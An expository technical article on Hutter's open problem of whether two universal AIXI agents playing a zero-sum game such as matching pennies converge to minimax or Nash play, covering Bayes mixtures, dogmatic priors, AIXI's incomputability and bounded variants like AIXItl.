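# Whether two universal learning agents reach minimax or Nash play against each other

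## Universal agents, zero-sum games and the question Hutter asked

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts with no knowledge of the world it acts in. It predicts with a mixture of all computable hypotheses, weighted toward simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed the model in 2000 as a formal theory of general intelligence. No program can compute AIXI's predictions exactly, so it serves as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. An agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment is called universal, and AIXI is the standard example.

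In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. In game theory, the standard advice for such games is to follow a minimax strategy, which secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter asked whether two AIXI agents playing such a game against each other converge to minimax play. The usual theorems do not apply because they assume a computable environment, and each agent's environment includes the other AIXI, which is not computable.

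### Predicting with a Bayes mixture

The predictive half of AIXI comes from Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s on sequence prediction. A source emits symbols one after another according to an unknown probability distribution μ, and a predictor has to assign probabilities to the next symbol given the symbols so far. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the Bayesian way to do this. The predictor starts from a hypothesis class, a countable set of candidate distributions ν. It gives each candidate a positive prior weight w_ν, with the weights adding up to at most one, and predicts with the weighted average

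ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability under ν that the sequence begins with the string x. This average is the Bayes mixture. After the string x, its forecast for a next symbol a is ξ(xa)/ξ(x). The weights shift as symbols arrive: the posterior weight of ν is w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x), so a hypothesis gains if it gave the observed symbols a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses if it gave them a lower one.

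If the true distribution μ is in the class, it contributes one term to the sum. Dropping all the other terms leaves

ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every x.

This property is called dominance. The mixture assigns every sequence at least w_μ times its true probability, however long the sequence is.

Dominance guarantees that ξ learns to predict the source. This is simple to show when the source is deterministic, meaning that it always emits the same sequence. Then μ gives every beginning of that sequence probability 1, so ξ must give every beginning probability at least w_μ. ξ's probability for a beginning is the product of its one-step forecasts, and this product can stay above w_μ only if the forecasts approach 1 quickly. If p is the probability ξ gave to the symbol that came next, the forecast error is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The errors over all time therefore add up to at most ln(1/w_μ).

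For a random source, Hutter proves a corresponding bound in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over all symbols and time steps, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w_μ). The proof uses relative entropy, the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)), which by dominance is at most ln(1/w_μ) for strings of any length. Relative entropy is also a sum of one term per time step, each at least as large as the expected squared error at that step. Solomonoff had proved the binary case in 1978, and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) extends the result to countable alphabets.

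If the true distribution μ has prior weight 1/1024, the expected total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 6.9, and the expected number of steps on which a forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 693. Decisions based on the mixture are also nearly as good as decisions based on μ, as long as they do not influence the sequence. For example, if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1 and a predictor that knew μ would lose 10,000 units in total, the loss bound in Hutter's 2007 paper implies that a predictor using the mixture would lose at most about 10,760.

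All of this requires μ to be in the class, or at least close to it. Hutter notes that the bound still holds, with an added constant c, if μ is outside the class but some member stays within relative entropy c of μ for ever. For a source outside the class, one must still prove that such a member exists, since dominance alone does not guarantee it.

Solomonoff's contribution was to fix the class and the weights once and for all. Take a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips as its program. His prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

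M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Short programs dominate the sum, so regular strings get high probability and patternless ones get low probability. M is also a Bayes mixture. Its class consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures: "lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the probabilities from below without ever knowing how much is missing, and a semimeasure is a distribution that may lose some probability because some programs never produce further output. The weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Since this class contains every computable distribution, the convergence bound holds for any computable μ, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, and it comes to K(μ)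 ln 2. A bound on the total does not fix when the errors fall, however. At time steps with very short descriptions, M can still predict poorly late in the sequence.

### How AIXI chooses an action

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but a move in a game may change what the opponent does next. AIXI therefore needs a model in which actions have consequences. It interacts with its environment in cycles: in cycle k it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. Its lifetime is m cycles. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* gives the whole agent in one line:

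a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum takes in only those programs q that, when the universal machine U runs them on the chosen actions, output exactly the sequence of observations and rewards under consideration.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that computes every observation and reward resulting from the actions a_1 to a_m, so it describes a complete candidate environment. Each program that fits the sequence adds 2^(−ℓ(q)) to the last sum, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. The observations and rewards before cycle k have already occurred, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs that contradict them. The formula also covers random environments, since a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

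The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums in front of it make up a plan. Each Σ averages over what the environment may return, weighted by the programs that would return it, and each max chooses the best action in each case. At the far left, arg max gives the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, receives a new observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

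For one player in a two-player game, the world consists of the rules and the opponent's policy, the rule by which the opponent picks an action after each history. The q's include programs for "these rules with an opponent who always repeats the last move" and "these rules with an opponent who plays at random". Hutter compares the alternating maxima and sums with minimax search, where a program looks ahead by alternating its own best move with the opponent's most damaging reply. But AIXI takes an average where minimax search takes a minimum. It will exploit any weakness it believes the opponent has, and the formula does not protect it against the worst case.

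The same construction works for hypothesis classes other than Solomonoff's. For any countable class M of environments with a Bayes mixture ξ, Hutter writes AIξ for the agent that maximises expected reward under ξ. Such an agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning it does as well as possible according to its current beliefs, which may be wrong.

### Zero-sum games and the value of the game

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the issues arise. In every round players A and B each show one side of a coin, at the same moment. A wins if the sides match and B wins if they differ. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the game with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing:

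| A's reward, B's reward | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The rewards add up to 1 in every cell. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward makes the sum zero without changing the players' incentives, so the game counts as zero-sum.

If A always shows heads, an opponent who knows this wins every time, and always showing tails is no better. Now suppose A shows heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p but not the outcome of A's coin will show tails when p is above 1/2 and heads when it is below, so A wins with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = 1/2, where A wins half the time. B can likewise hold A to 1/2 by showing heads half the time, so the highest winning chance A can guarantee equals the lowest B can hold A to.

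John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures coincide in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, provided that the players may randomise. This is the minimax theorem. For a payoff u to the first player, with p and q ranging over randomised strategies of the two sides, it states that

max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q).

The common number is the value of the game. A minimax strategy guarantees the maximising player an expected payoff of at least this value, or lets the minimising player hold that payoff to at most this value. In matching pennies the value is 1/2. If the players could not randomise, the left side would be 0 and the right side 1.

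In games generally, policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the others, so that no player could gain by changing policy alone. Learning agents seldom reach one exactly, and the literature mostly allows a tolerance, ε. A policy is an ε-best response if its expected payoff is less than ε below the best achievable against the opponent's actual policy, and policies that are all ε-best responses form an ε-Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are the pairs of minimax strategies. Matching pennies has only one, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Every policy wins half the time against an opponent who plays this way, so a player in equilibrium has no reason to randomise except that the opponent could exploit a bias.

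In chess, by contrast, the players move in turn and see the whole position, so randomising a move hides nothing from the opponent. One can work backwards from the finished positions, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. This yields a minimax strategy with a definite move in every position. The calculation is far too large for any computer, but the strategy exists, and an agent that never randomises could follow it.

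### What converging to minimax can mean

In a repeated game such as matching pennies, "converging to minimax" could mean that the payoffs, the move frequencies or the policies themselves converge.

Payoff convergence means that each player's average reward per round approaches that player's share of the value, here 1/2. Frequency convergence means that each player's proportions of heads and tails approach the minimax mix. Neither implies the other. If A alternates strictly between heads and tails, A's frequencies match the minimax mix, but an opponent who has noticed the pattern wins every round. If A always shows heads while B alternates, both average 1/2, although A's frequencies are as far from the minimax mix as possible.

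Policy convergence is the strictest reading. It requires that, after each history, the player's probabilities for the next move approach one half each. If A's policy converges this way, A's average payoff and frequencies also converge, whatever B does.

AIXI cannot converge in this strict sense in matching pennies. Its formula ends in an arg max, which returns a single action. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the agent shows one side with probability 1 in every round, so its probability of showing heads never gets closer to 1/2. Leaving aside effects on later rounds, if A forecasts a probability of 0.5001 that B will show heads, A shows heads with certainty. If the rule for ties were to toss a coin, AIXI would randomise only after histories in which both actions have exactly the same expected reward. The same difficulty applies to Bayes-optimal play in general, because choosing randomly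 between two actions never gives a higher expected reward than taking the better one. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Bayes-optimal policies can always be made deterministic.

Two deterministic policies cannot form an ε-Nash equilibrium of this game for any ε below 1/2. Exactly one player wins each round, so their average payoffs add up to 1. A player who knew the other's deterministic policy could win every round, so a best response earns an average of 1. The amounts by which the two players fall short of their best responses therefore add up to 1, and at least one player falls short by 1/2 or more.

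Payoff and frequency convergence remain possible for AIXI. A deterministic sequence of moves can contain equal proportions of heads and tails and still have no pattern the opponent can detect, so the opponent does no better against it than against a fair coin. The arg max does not determine whether two AIXI agents produce such sequences for each other. Policy convergence is also possible in chess-like games.

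### Problem 5(j)

Hutter asked the question in his 2009 article, as item (j) of the section on the optimality of AIXI, under the heading "Grain of truth problem". The phrase goes back to the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if their beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do.

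Two agents, A and B, play a two-person zero-sum game. Each observes the other's actions, and the rules of the game determine the rewards. In his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter had already analysed the case in which A is AIXI and B is a perfect minimax player. In the new case, both agents are AIXI. Hutter thought that both might be able to learn the game and improve towards minimax play or, more generally, a Nash equilibrium. But neither agent is a computable environment for the other, so each lies outside the other's hypothesis class. He suspected that this problem was not specific to Solomonoff's class, because for most classes M, and perhaps for all, the Bayes-optimal agent AIξ built on M seems to fall outside M.

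He then posed three questions. Is there an interesting class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agent, or at least a version of that agent with limits on computing time and program length? Do two AIXI agents converge to optimal minimax players? Do AIXI agents perform well in multi-agent settings generally? The article does not define convergence. Under the strict reading, the answer to the second question is already no for matching pennies, so the question must concern payoffs or frequencies in that game, or games in which minimax play needs no randomness.

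In Hutter's opinion, this was the most important fundamental problem in game theory and multi-agent systems, and he thought a satisfactory solution would be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award. In rough rankings of the 28 open problems at the end of the article, he put Problem 5(j) first for importance or interest, third for difficulty and fourth for the time it would take. The ordering is loose, since earlier in the article he had called a different question, what it means for an agent to be optimal, the most important one about AIXI's optimality.

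The questions about classes and convergence can have separate answers. Leike and colleagues addressed the first by constructing a large class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same framework to agents that also predict their own actions. But an agent built on a new class has different beliefs from AIXI, so a convergence theorem about such agents does not apply to the two AIXIs in Hutter's question without further argument.

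## One universal agent against a computable opponent

Hutter's question is hard because both players are AIXIs. If only A is an AIXI and B follows a program, which may toss coins, then the program and the rules of the game together form a computable environment. A's hypothesis class contains this environment, so the convergence bound applies, but it covers only what A experiences. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not the rewards of actions it does not take, so it can predict the results of its own play perfectly and still miss a much better strategy.

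### A perfect minimax player

Hutter analyzed play against a perfect minimax player in his 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and again in section 6.3 of his 2005 book. The game is deterministic and the players move in turn, as in chess. Every game lasts the same number of moves, with dummy moves added to shorter games, and A receives a reward only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. B always makes the move that leaves A with the worst result, assuming best play afterwards.

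Hutter starts with an agent that knows both the rules and B's policy. Its formula has the same alternating maxima and averages as AIXI's. B's reply is certain and is the worst one for A, so each average has only one term and equals the minimum. The formula therefore becomes the one for minimax play. The same holds for a series of games, provided that the agent plans at least to the end of the current one. It no longer holds if games vary in length and the total number of moves is fixed, because a strong player then gains by finishing quickly and may prefer a quick draw to a slow win.

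These results are proved for the agent that knows its environment. For AIXI, which has to learn the rules from its results, Hutter gives only what he calls an informal argument. A result with three possible outcomes carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so a game whose rules take K bits to describe needs a number of games at least proportional to K. The real number would be far larger, because a beginner loses almost every game to a perfect player, and a nearly certain result carries almost no information. Hutter expected AIXI to learn the game eventually, and he expected no other method to learn it faster without extra information. He thought the agent would need rewards for good moves during the game to learn even noughts and crosses in a realistic time.

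### Three kinds of opponent at matching pennies

Suppose first that B alternates between heads and tails, whatever A does. A wins when the coins match, so it has to predict a fixed sequence. According to Hutter's 2000 report, a version of AIXI that maximises only the next reward makes fewer than 2^(K+c) errors on any computable sequence, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence and c is a constant.

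The proof adds up the weight of the programs that each error eliminates. The programs that describe B correctly have a total weight of at least α = 2^(−K−c). Whenever A picks the wrong coin, these programs predict that the other coin would win. A chose its coin anyway, so programs with a total weight of at least α must have predicted that this coin would win, and the loss refutes them. All the programs together weigh at most 1, so this can happen at most 1/α times. If K + c is 10 bits, A loses fewer than 1,024 rounds and wins all the others. Hutter suspected that a much better bound, proportional to K, holds but could not prove it.

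If B tosses a fair coin instead, it is playing its side of the equilibrium, and all of A's policies do equally well. *The IMP game* (2016) notes that equilibrium play in the repeated game also requires each toss to be independent of all earlier ones. A's forecasts approach one half, and small remaining differences between the hypotheses, or the tie-breaking rule, decide which side A shows. A may show heads in every round forever and still be playing a best response.

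An opponent who reacts to A's past moves poses a different problem. Suppose B₁ shows heads with probability 0.6 until A has shown tails ten times in a row, and always shows heads after that. If A always shows heads, it wins 60% of the rounds. If A instead shows tails ten times in a row, it wins four of those rounds on average instead of six, but it can then win every later round. Suppose B₂ behaves the same way until A's tenth tails in a row, but then tosses a fair coin in every later round. Against B₂, showing ten tails permanently lowers A's winning rate from 60% to 50%.

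A cannot tell B₁ from B₂ until it has shown ten tails in a row, so whether it runs this experiment depends on its prior. If A considers only these two opponents and many rounds remain, the experiment is worthwhile when the probability p of B₁ satisfies 0.4p > 0.1(1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/5.

An agent that maximises only the next reward never runs such an experiment. Hutter's 2000 report illustrates this with an agent looking for the lower of two unknown numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. It looks at one and finds a 2. The expected value of the other is 2.5, so it goes back to the 2 every time and never looks at the other. The error bound for the alternating player relies on this short horizon, which rules out exploration. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* simulates matches of 2×2 games partly because playing them well can require active learning.

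### Best responses and minimax strategies

The minimax strategy wins half the time against each of these opponents. The best response to the alternating player wins every round, and the best response to B₁ does so in the long run. Neither best response protects against a different opponent. Hutter argues in his 2000 report, and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that minimax play is optimal only if both players are rational, and that AIXI should exploit an opponent who is not.

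AIXI can therefore learn everything about an opponent without getting closer to a minimax strategy. In Hutter's chess-like game, the best response in each position is the minimax move because B punishes every mistake. In matching pennies, every strategy has the same expected payoff against a perfect minimax opponent. If two AIXIs approach minimax play in that game, it must be because each exploits the other's patterns until none are left.

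A best response earns at least the value of the game, because the minimax strategy is always available. If AIXI learned to respond optimally to every computable opponent, it would earn at least that value against each of them.

### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. He proves that if a countable class has a self-optimising policy, then the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is also self-optimising.

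The proof is short. Let V_ν(p) be the total reward that policy p can expect in environment ν over a lifetime of m rounds, and V*_ν the highest total that any policy can expect there. Let p_ξ be the Bayes-optimal policy, q the self-optimising one and μ the true environment. Then

w_μ [V*_μ − V_μ(p_ξ)] ≤ Σ_ν w_ν [V*_ν − V_ν(p_ξ)] ≤ Σ_ν w_ν [V*_ν − V_ν(q)].

The first inequality holds because the sum only adds nonnegative terms. The second holds because p_ξ, by definition, maximises the weighted sum of the V_ν. The right-hand side divided by m goes to zero as m grows, so the left-hand side divided by m does too. This version compares agents with longer and longer lifetimes. Hutter also proves a version for a single agent that discounts future rewards.

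The theorem applies when B's chance of showing heads depends only on the coins of the previous round and is always strictly between 0 and 1. A can then bring back any situation, so no mistake has permanent consequences. Hutter calls the class containing such opponents ergodic Markov decision processes, and describes a self-optimising policy for it. In a match of m rounds, the policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) rounds (10,000 in a match of a million), estimates the probabilities, and then plays the best response to the estimates. Its average shortfall shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3). By the theorem, a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are exactly these opponents also earns, in the long run, what a best response would. The discounted version of the theorem requires a planning horizon that grows without limit, which excludes the usual geometric discounting.

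No self-optimising policy exists for the class of all computable opponents, because no policy is optimal against both B₁ and B₂. These two behave identically until A has shown ten tails in a row, so any policy has the same probability r of ever doing so against either. Its long-run winning rate is at most 0.6 + 0.4r against B₁ and 0.6 − 0.1r against B₂, so it can be optimal against B₁ only if r is 1 and against B₂ only if r is 0. The theorem's premise therefore fails for AIXI's class, and it gives no guarantee for AIXI.

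Hutter's 2002 paper also proves that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result does hold for the class of all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto-optimal in that class, including one that always shows heads.

### Dogmatic priors

How badly AIXI can do depends on its prior. The choice of universal machine fixes the weights of the programs, and Leike and Hutter construct choices that make AIXI keep to almost any policy one likes. Take a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the discounted average of future rewards. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent departs from π, its reward drops to 0 and stays there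 for ever. The paper calls this outcome hell. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

ξ′ is still universal, since every computable environment keeps ε/2 times its old weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical forecasts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) for ever. If it departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, which gives an average of at most ε/(1 + ε), less than ε. If it follows π, it expects as much as it would under ξ. While that is more than ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

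With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. The prior does little harm to prediction, because shrinking each weight by a factor of 200 raises the convergence bound by only ln 200, or about 5.3. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly but has a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent keeps averaging one third per bit, while random guessing would average one half.

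The same thing can happen in matching pennies. Let π be the policy of always showing heads, and let B show heads in every tenth round and tails in the others. While A follows π, it wins one round in ten. With geometric discounting and a small enough ε, A's expected reward never falls to ε during this match, so A shows heads forever. Tossing a fair coin would win half the rounds on average, and a best response would win all of them. So a universal prior does not ensure that AIXI earns even the value of the game against a very simple program.

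B can also be a second AIXI, with a prior that is dogmatic about the ten-round schedule. Leike and Hutter consider only one agent, but their theorem holds for any history in which the agent has kept to its policy and still expects more than ε, whatever produced that history. With a suitable ε for each agent, A keeps showing heads, B keeps to its schedule, and their average payoffs stay at 0.1 and 0.9. The answer to Hutter's question is therefore no for these two priors, even if only the payoffs have to converge. Over a fixed finite lifetime the theorem is stronger, because every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. A could then show heads and B tails in every round.

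Such priors are hard to rule out on the grounds that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them should count as unnatural, but no accepted criterion separates natural machines from unnatural ones. Requiring that a standard machine can simulate the chosen machine with a short program doesn't exclude these priors, because the program only has to specify π and ε, and "always show heads" takes very few bits. The problem also arises outside Solomonoff's class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the construction to classes that do not contain their own mixture, by pairing each environment with a variant that has much more prior weight and punishes departures from π.

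However, the threat of hell works only if A doesn't know the rules. An agent that knows it is playing matching pennies, and is uncertain only about B's policy, knows that choosing by a fair coin flip wins half the time against any opponent. It therefore always expects at least 1/2 from its best policy, and would not keep to one that it expects to win only a tenth of the rounds. It could still miss a better result because it fears how the opponent would react. For example, an agent that believes it is playing B₂ settles for 60% against B₁.

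AIXI explores too little even without a deliberately bad prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI eventually plays optimally on average in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI at some point stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter recount this result in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) and construct a similar agent that explores more. Their agent plays optimally on average in the limit in all deterministic computable environments, for some kinds of discounting, including geometric. Thompson sampling, which Leike and colleagues use for games with unknown rules, also adds exploration.

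More exploration can also permanently reduce the reward available to the agent. These guarantees don't rule that out, because they compare the agent with the best it can still do from its present situation, not with what it could have earned from the start. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself in the first step. It is asymptotically optimal because it receives 0 from then on whatever it does. In the match against B₂, an agent that has tried the ten tails wins half the rounds from then on, which is the best it can still do, but it would have won 60% if it had never explored.

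## Why a second universal agent falls outside the first one's hypotheses

A has the true opponent among its hypotheses from the start when it plays a program such as B₂, but not when it plays another AIXI. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter attributes this to AIXI being incomputable. Incomputability alone doesn't exclude B, because A's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures also includes A's own mixture ξ, which is incomputable too. Whether B belongs to the class depends on how far from computable its actions are.

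### How far AIXI is from computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the help a program would need to solve them. At the lowest level, Δ₁, a program can compute the answer unaided. At Δ₂, a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but it can't detect when they have settled. These problems are called limit-computable, and a program could solve them outright if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. At Δ₃, even a program with a halting oracle can only converge on the answer, and Δ₄ is one level higher.

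Solomonoff's prior M(x) lies between Δ₁ (computable) and Δ₂ (limit-computable). One can approximate it by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each program whose output begins with x. This total never falls, so M(x) is lower semicomputable. The forecast for the next symbol is the ratio M(xa)/M(x). The estimates of both terms rise as the computation runs, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall. It converges, so the forecast is limit-computable, but no program can approach it steadily from one side.

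To choose an action, AIXI must also compare expected rewards. If two actions differ in value, good enough approximations eventually show which is better. If they are exactly equal, the approximations may swap the lead for ever, and no finite computation reveals the tie. This raises AIXI's level by one. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids the problem, since it can round the values before comparing them. Leike and Hutter arrive at these levels:

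| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Endless life with discounting, Hutter's original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Endless life with discounting, recursive definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The two definitions differ because some hypotheses in the class describe worlds that may end. Hutter's original formula counts rewards only in histories that go on forever, while Leike and Hutter's recursive definition counts every reward received before the end. Under the original formula, the agent therefore chooses a tiny reward in a world that continues forever with no further reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world.

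The levels in the table are upper limits. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any universal machine, but their sharper lower limits hold only for machines built for the proof. With one such machine, even an agent that comes within 1/9 of optimal has to solve the halting problem. The agent's prior gives a large weight to a world where it must choose between two actions at a point numbered n. The first action gives a reward of 1/2 in every later step. The second gives a reward of 1 in every later step if the nth program halts, and otherwise the world ends. The agent therefore picks the second action exactly when the program halts.

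Hutter's 2009 article called AIXI's actions limit-computable. For a finite lifetime, the 2015 results confirm this for an agent within ε of optimal, but show only that the exactly optimal agent is in Δ₃.

Strictly speaking, an AIXI with one fixed, finite lifetime does lie in A's class. If B lives for exactly a million rounds, its policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table. Leike and Hutter point this out and therefore treat the lifetime as an input to the agent. Having B in its class may not help A much. The bound on A's total forecast error is K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for B's table, and the bound is uninformative if K is as large as the number of rounds. In an endless match with discounted rewards, no such finite table exists.

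### An opponent that could compute AIXI

Suppose a program could compute B's next coin in matching pennies from the coins B's opponent has shown so far. B wins when the coins differ, so a new opponent, C, could use the program to compute B's next coin and show the same one. If B ever departs from its policy, the coins differ and B wins that round. C then shows heads in every later round, and B can win them all by showing tails.

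C is a program, so B's class contains it with some positive weight w. While B follows its policy, it loses every round, and C predicts each of these rounds correctly, so C's weight never falls below w. By the convergence theorem, B learns to predict the results of its own play, so the reward it expects from its policy falls towards 0. But B expects at least w from deviating from its policy, because it assigns probability at least w to facing C, against which it would then win every round. If w is 2^(−20), B's policy stops being optimal once its expected reward drops below about one millionth. B's policy is optimal by definition, so the supposed program cannot exist.

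Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that AIXI is incomputable. Their adversarial environment gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows its policy and 1 at every step from its first deviation onward. C is the same environment in the form of a matching-pennies player.

A's class therefore does not contain B, which is a deterministic AIXI. A hypothesis that described B exactly would give probability 1 to B's true coins, whatever A showed, and 0 to all others. If a program could approximate these probabilities from below, it could compute B by waiting until one sequence of coins passed 1/2 and then outputting that sequence. This is impossible because B is not computable. The mixture that drives A is still in the class. The argument does not apply to it because it spreads its probability over many sequences, and a program can approximate a small probability from below without ever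 determining its exact value.

### A policy that no mixture can contain

Hutter suspected that most classes do not contain their own Bayes-optimal agent. A diagonal argument, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a given list, makes this plausible.

Suppose A knows the rules of matching pennies, and let ξ be its mixture over any countable class of policies that B might follow. Let D be a policy that in every round shows the side of the coin to which ξ assigns the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so after t rounds ξ assigns D's sequence of plays a probability of at most 2^(−t).

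Suppose that D were in the class with a prior weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1024. D is deterministic, so it gives its own sequence of coins probability 1, and by dominance ξ would always have to give that sequence at least 1/1024. After ten rounds, ξ gives it at most 1/1024, which dominance still allows. After the eleventh, ξ gives it at most 1/2048, which contradicts dominance. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction, which comes at round 1,001 if the weight is 2^(−1000). So D cannot have any positive weight.

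The other hypotheses predict D little better. A hypothesis with weight 2^(−10) can give D's first 30 coins a probability of at most 2^(−20), about one in a million, while a fair coin would give them 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The hypothesis's advantage over the fair coin never exceeds these ten bits, however long the match lasts. So no hypothesis in the class can predict D's coins much better than by treating them as fair coin tosses.

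A loses every round if it maximises only the next reward. It wins when the coins match, so it shows the coin it thinks B is more likely to show, and D shows the other. If ξ gives both coins equal probability, D shows the coin that A's tie-breaking rule doesn't pick. A's forecasts still approach one half, as they should for a fair coin. If the class includes the fair coin with weight 1/32, and p is the probability that ξ gives to D's coin, then the values of 1 − 2p, summed over all rounds, come to at most ln 32, or about 3.5. A therefore keeps expecting to win about half the time, but even a slight lean in its forecasts determines which coin it shows, which lets D win every round. If A had chosen by tossing a fair coin, it would have won half the rounds on average.

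AIXI is not D, because playing as D does would require A's exact forecasts, and AIXI has only its own mixture over programs, none of which is A. AIXI shows the side of the coin with the highest expected reward under that mixture, which need not be the side A thinks less likely. AIXI falls outside its own class because it is incomputable, not because of the diagonal argument. The diagonal argument proves more generally that no class can contain every policy that a player with access to the class's mixture could carry out. A class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents must therefore lack D.

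Some small classes of policies contain the policy of a Bayesian agent that uses the class as its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. A Bayesian agent that believes its opponent follows such a policy cooperates until the risk of an imminent defection becomes too great, then defects forever, so its own behaviour is also a policy in the class.

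Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to leave the agent's best policy outside the class. Against tit-for-tat, it can be better to cooperate again after a defection, but no policy in the class is the first to return to cooperation. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. They build a large class with an oracle that may answer at random. If a program asks which output it is less likely to give, intending to give that one, it gets no definite answer to contradict.

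### Limits on time and program length

If AIXI falls outside its own hypothesis class because its computing power is unlimited, limiting that power might seem to help. Hutter asked in 2009 whether a version with bounded time and program length could belong to its own class. He had already designed such an agent, AIXItl, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

AIXItl considers every program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first searches all formal proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their true expected reward under ξ. It then runs these programs in each cycle and takes the action with the highest estimate.

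AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each, so it needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle. This exceeds the time limit for the programs it considers by a factor of about 2^l. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, AIXItl needs about 10^36 steps per cycle, while each of those programs may take only a million. AIXItl's own program is short enough to meet the length limit, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits.

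If A allows its programs 2^l · t steps, its hypotheses can include B's algorithm, but A then takes far longer to run than B's limits allow, so B's hypotheses still exclude A. A full AIXI's hypotheses include both players, because AIXItl is computable and so belongs to the unrestricted class.

Hutter also considers a simpler design that keeps AIXI's formula but restricts the mixture to hypotheses within the limits. It also needs 2^l times as much computation as an agent that knows the environment and plans by brute force. He says such a restricted class may be too small for strategic games, because the opponent's policy may be hard to compute. He notes that no set of measures computable within a given time contains a universal one. The policy D shows why, since if a program could compute the mixture within the limit, D would need only slightly more time to compare two probabilities and pick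 the smaller.

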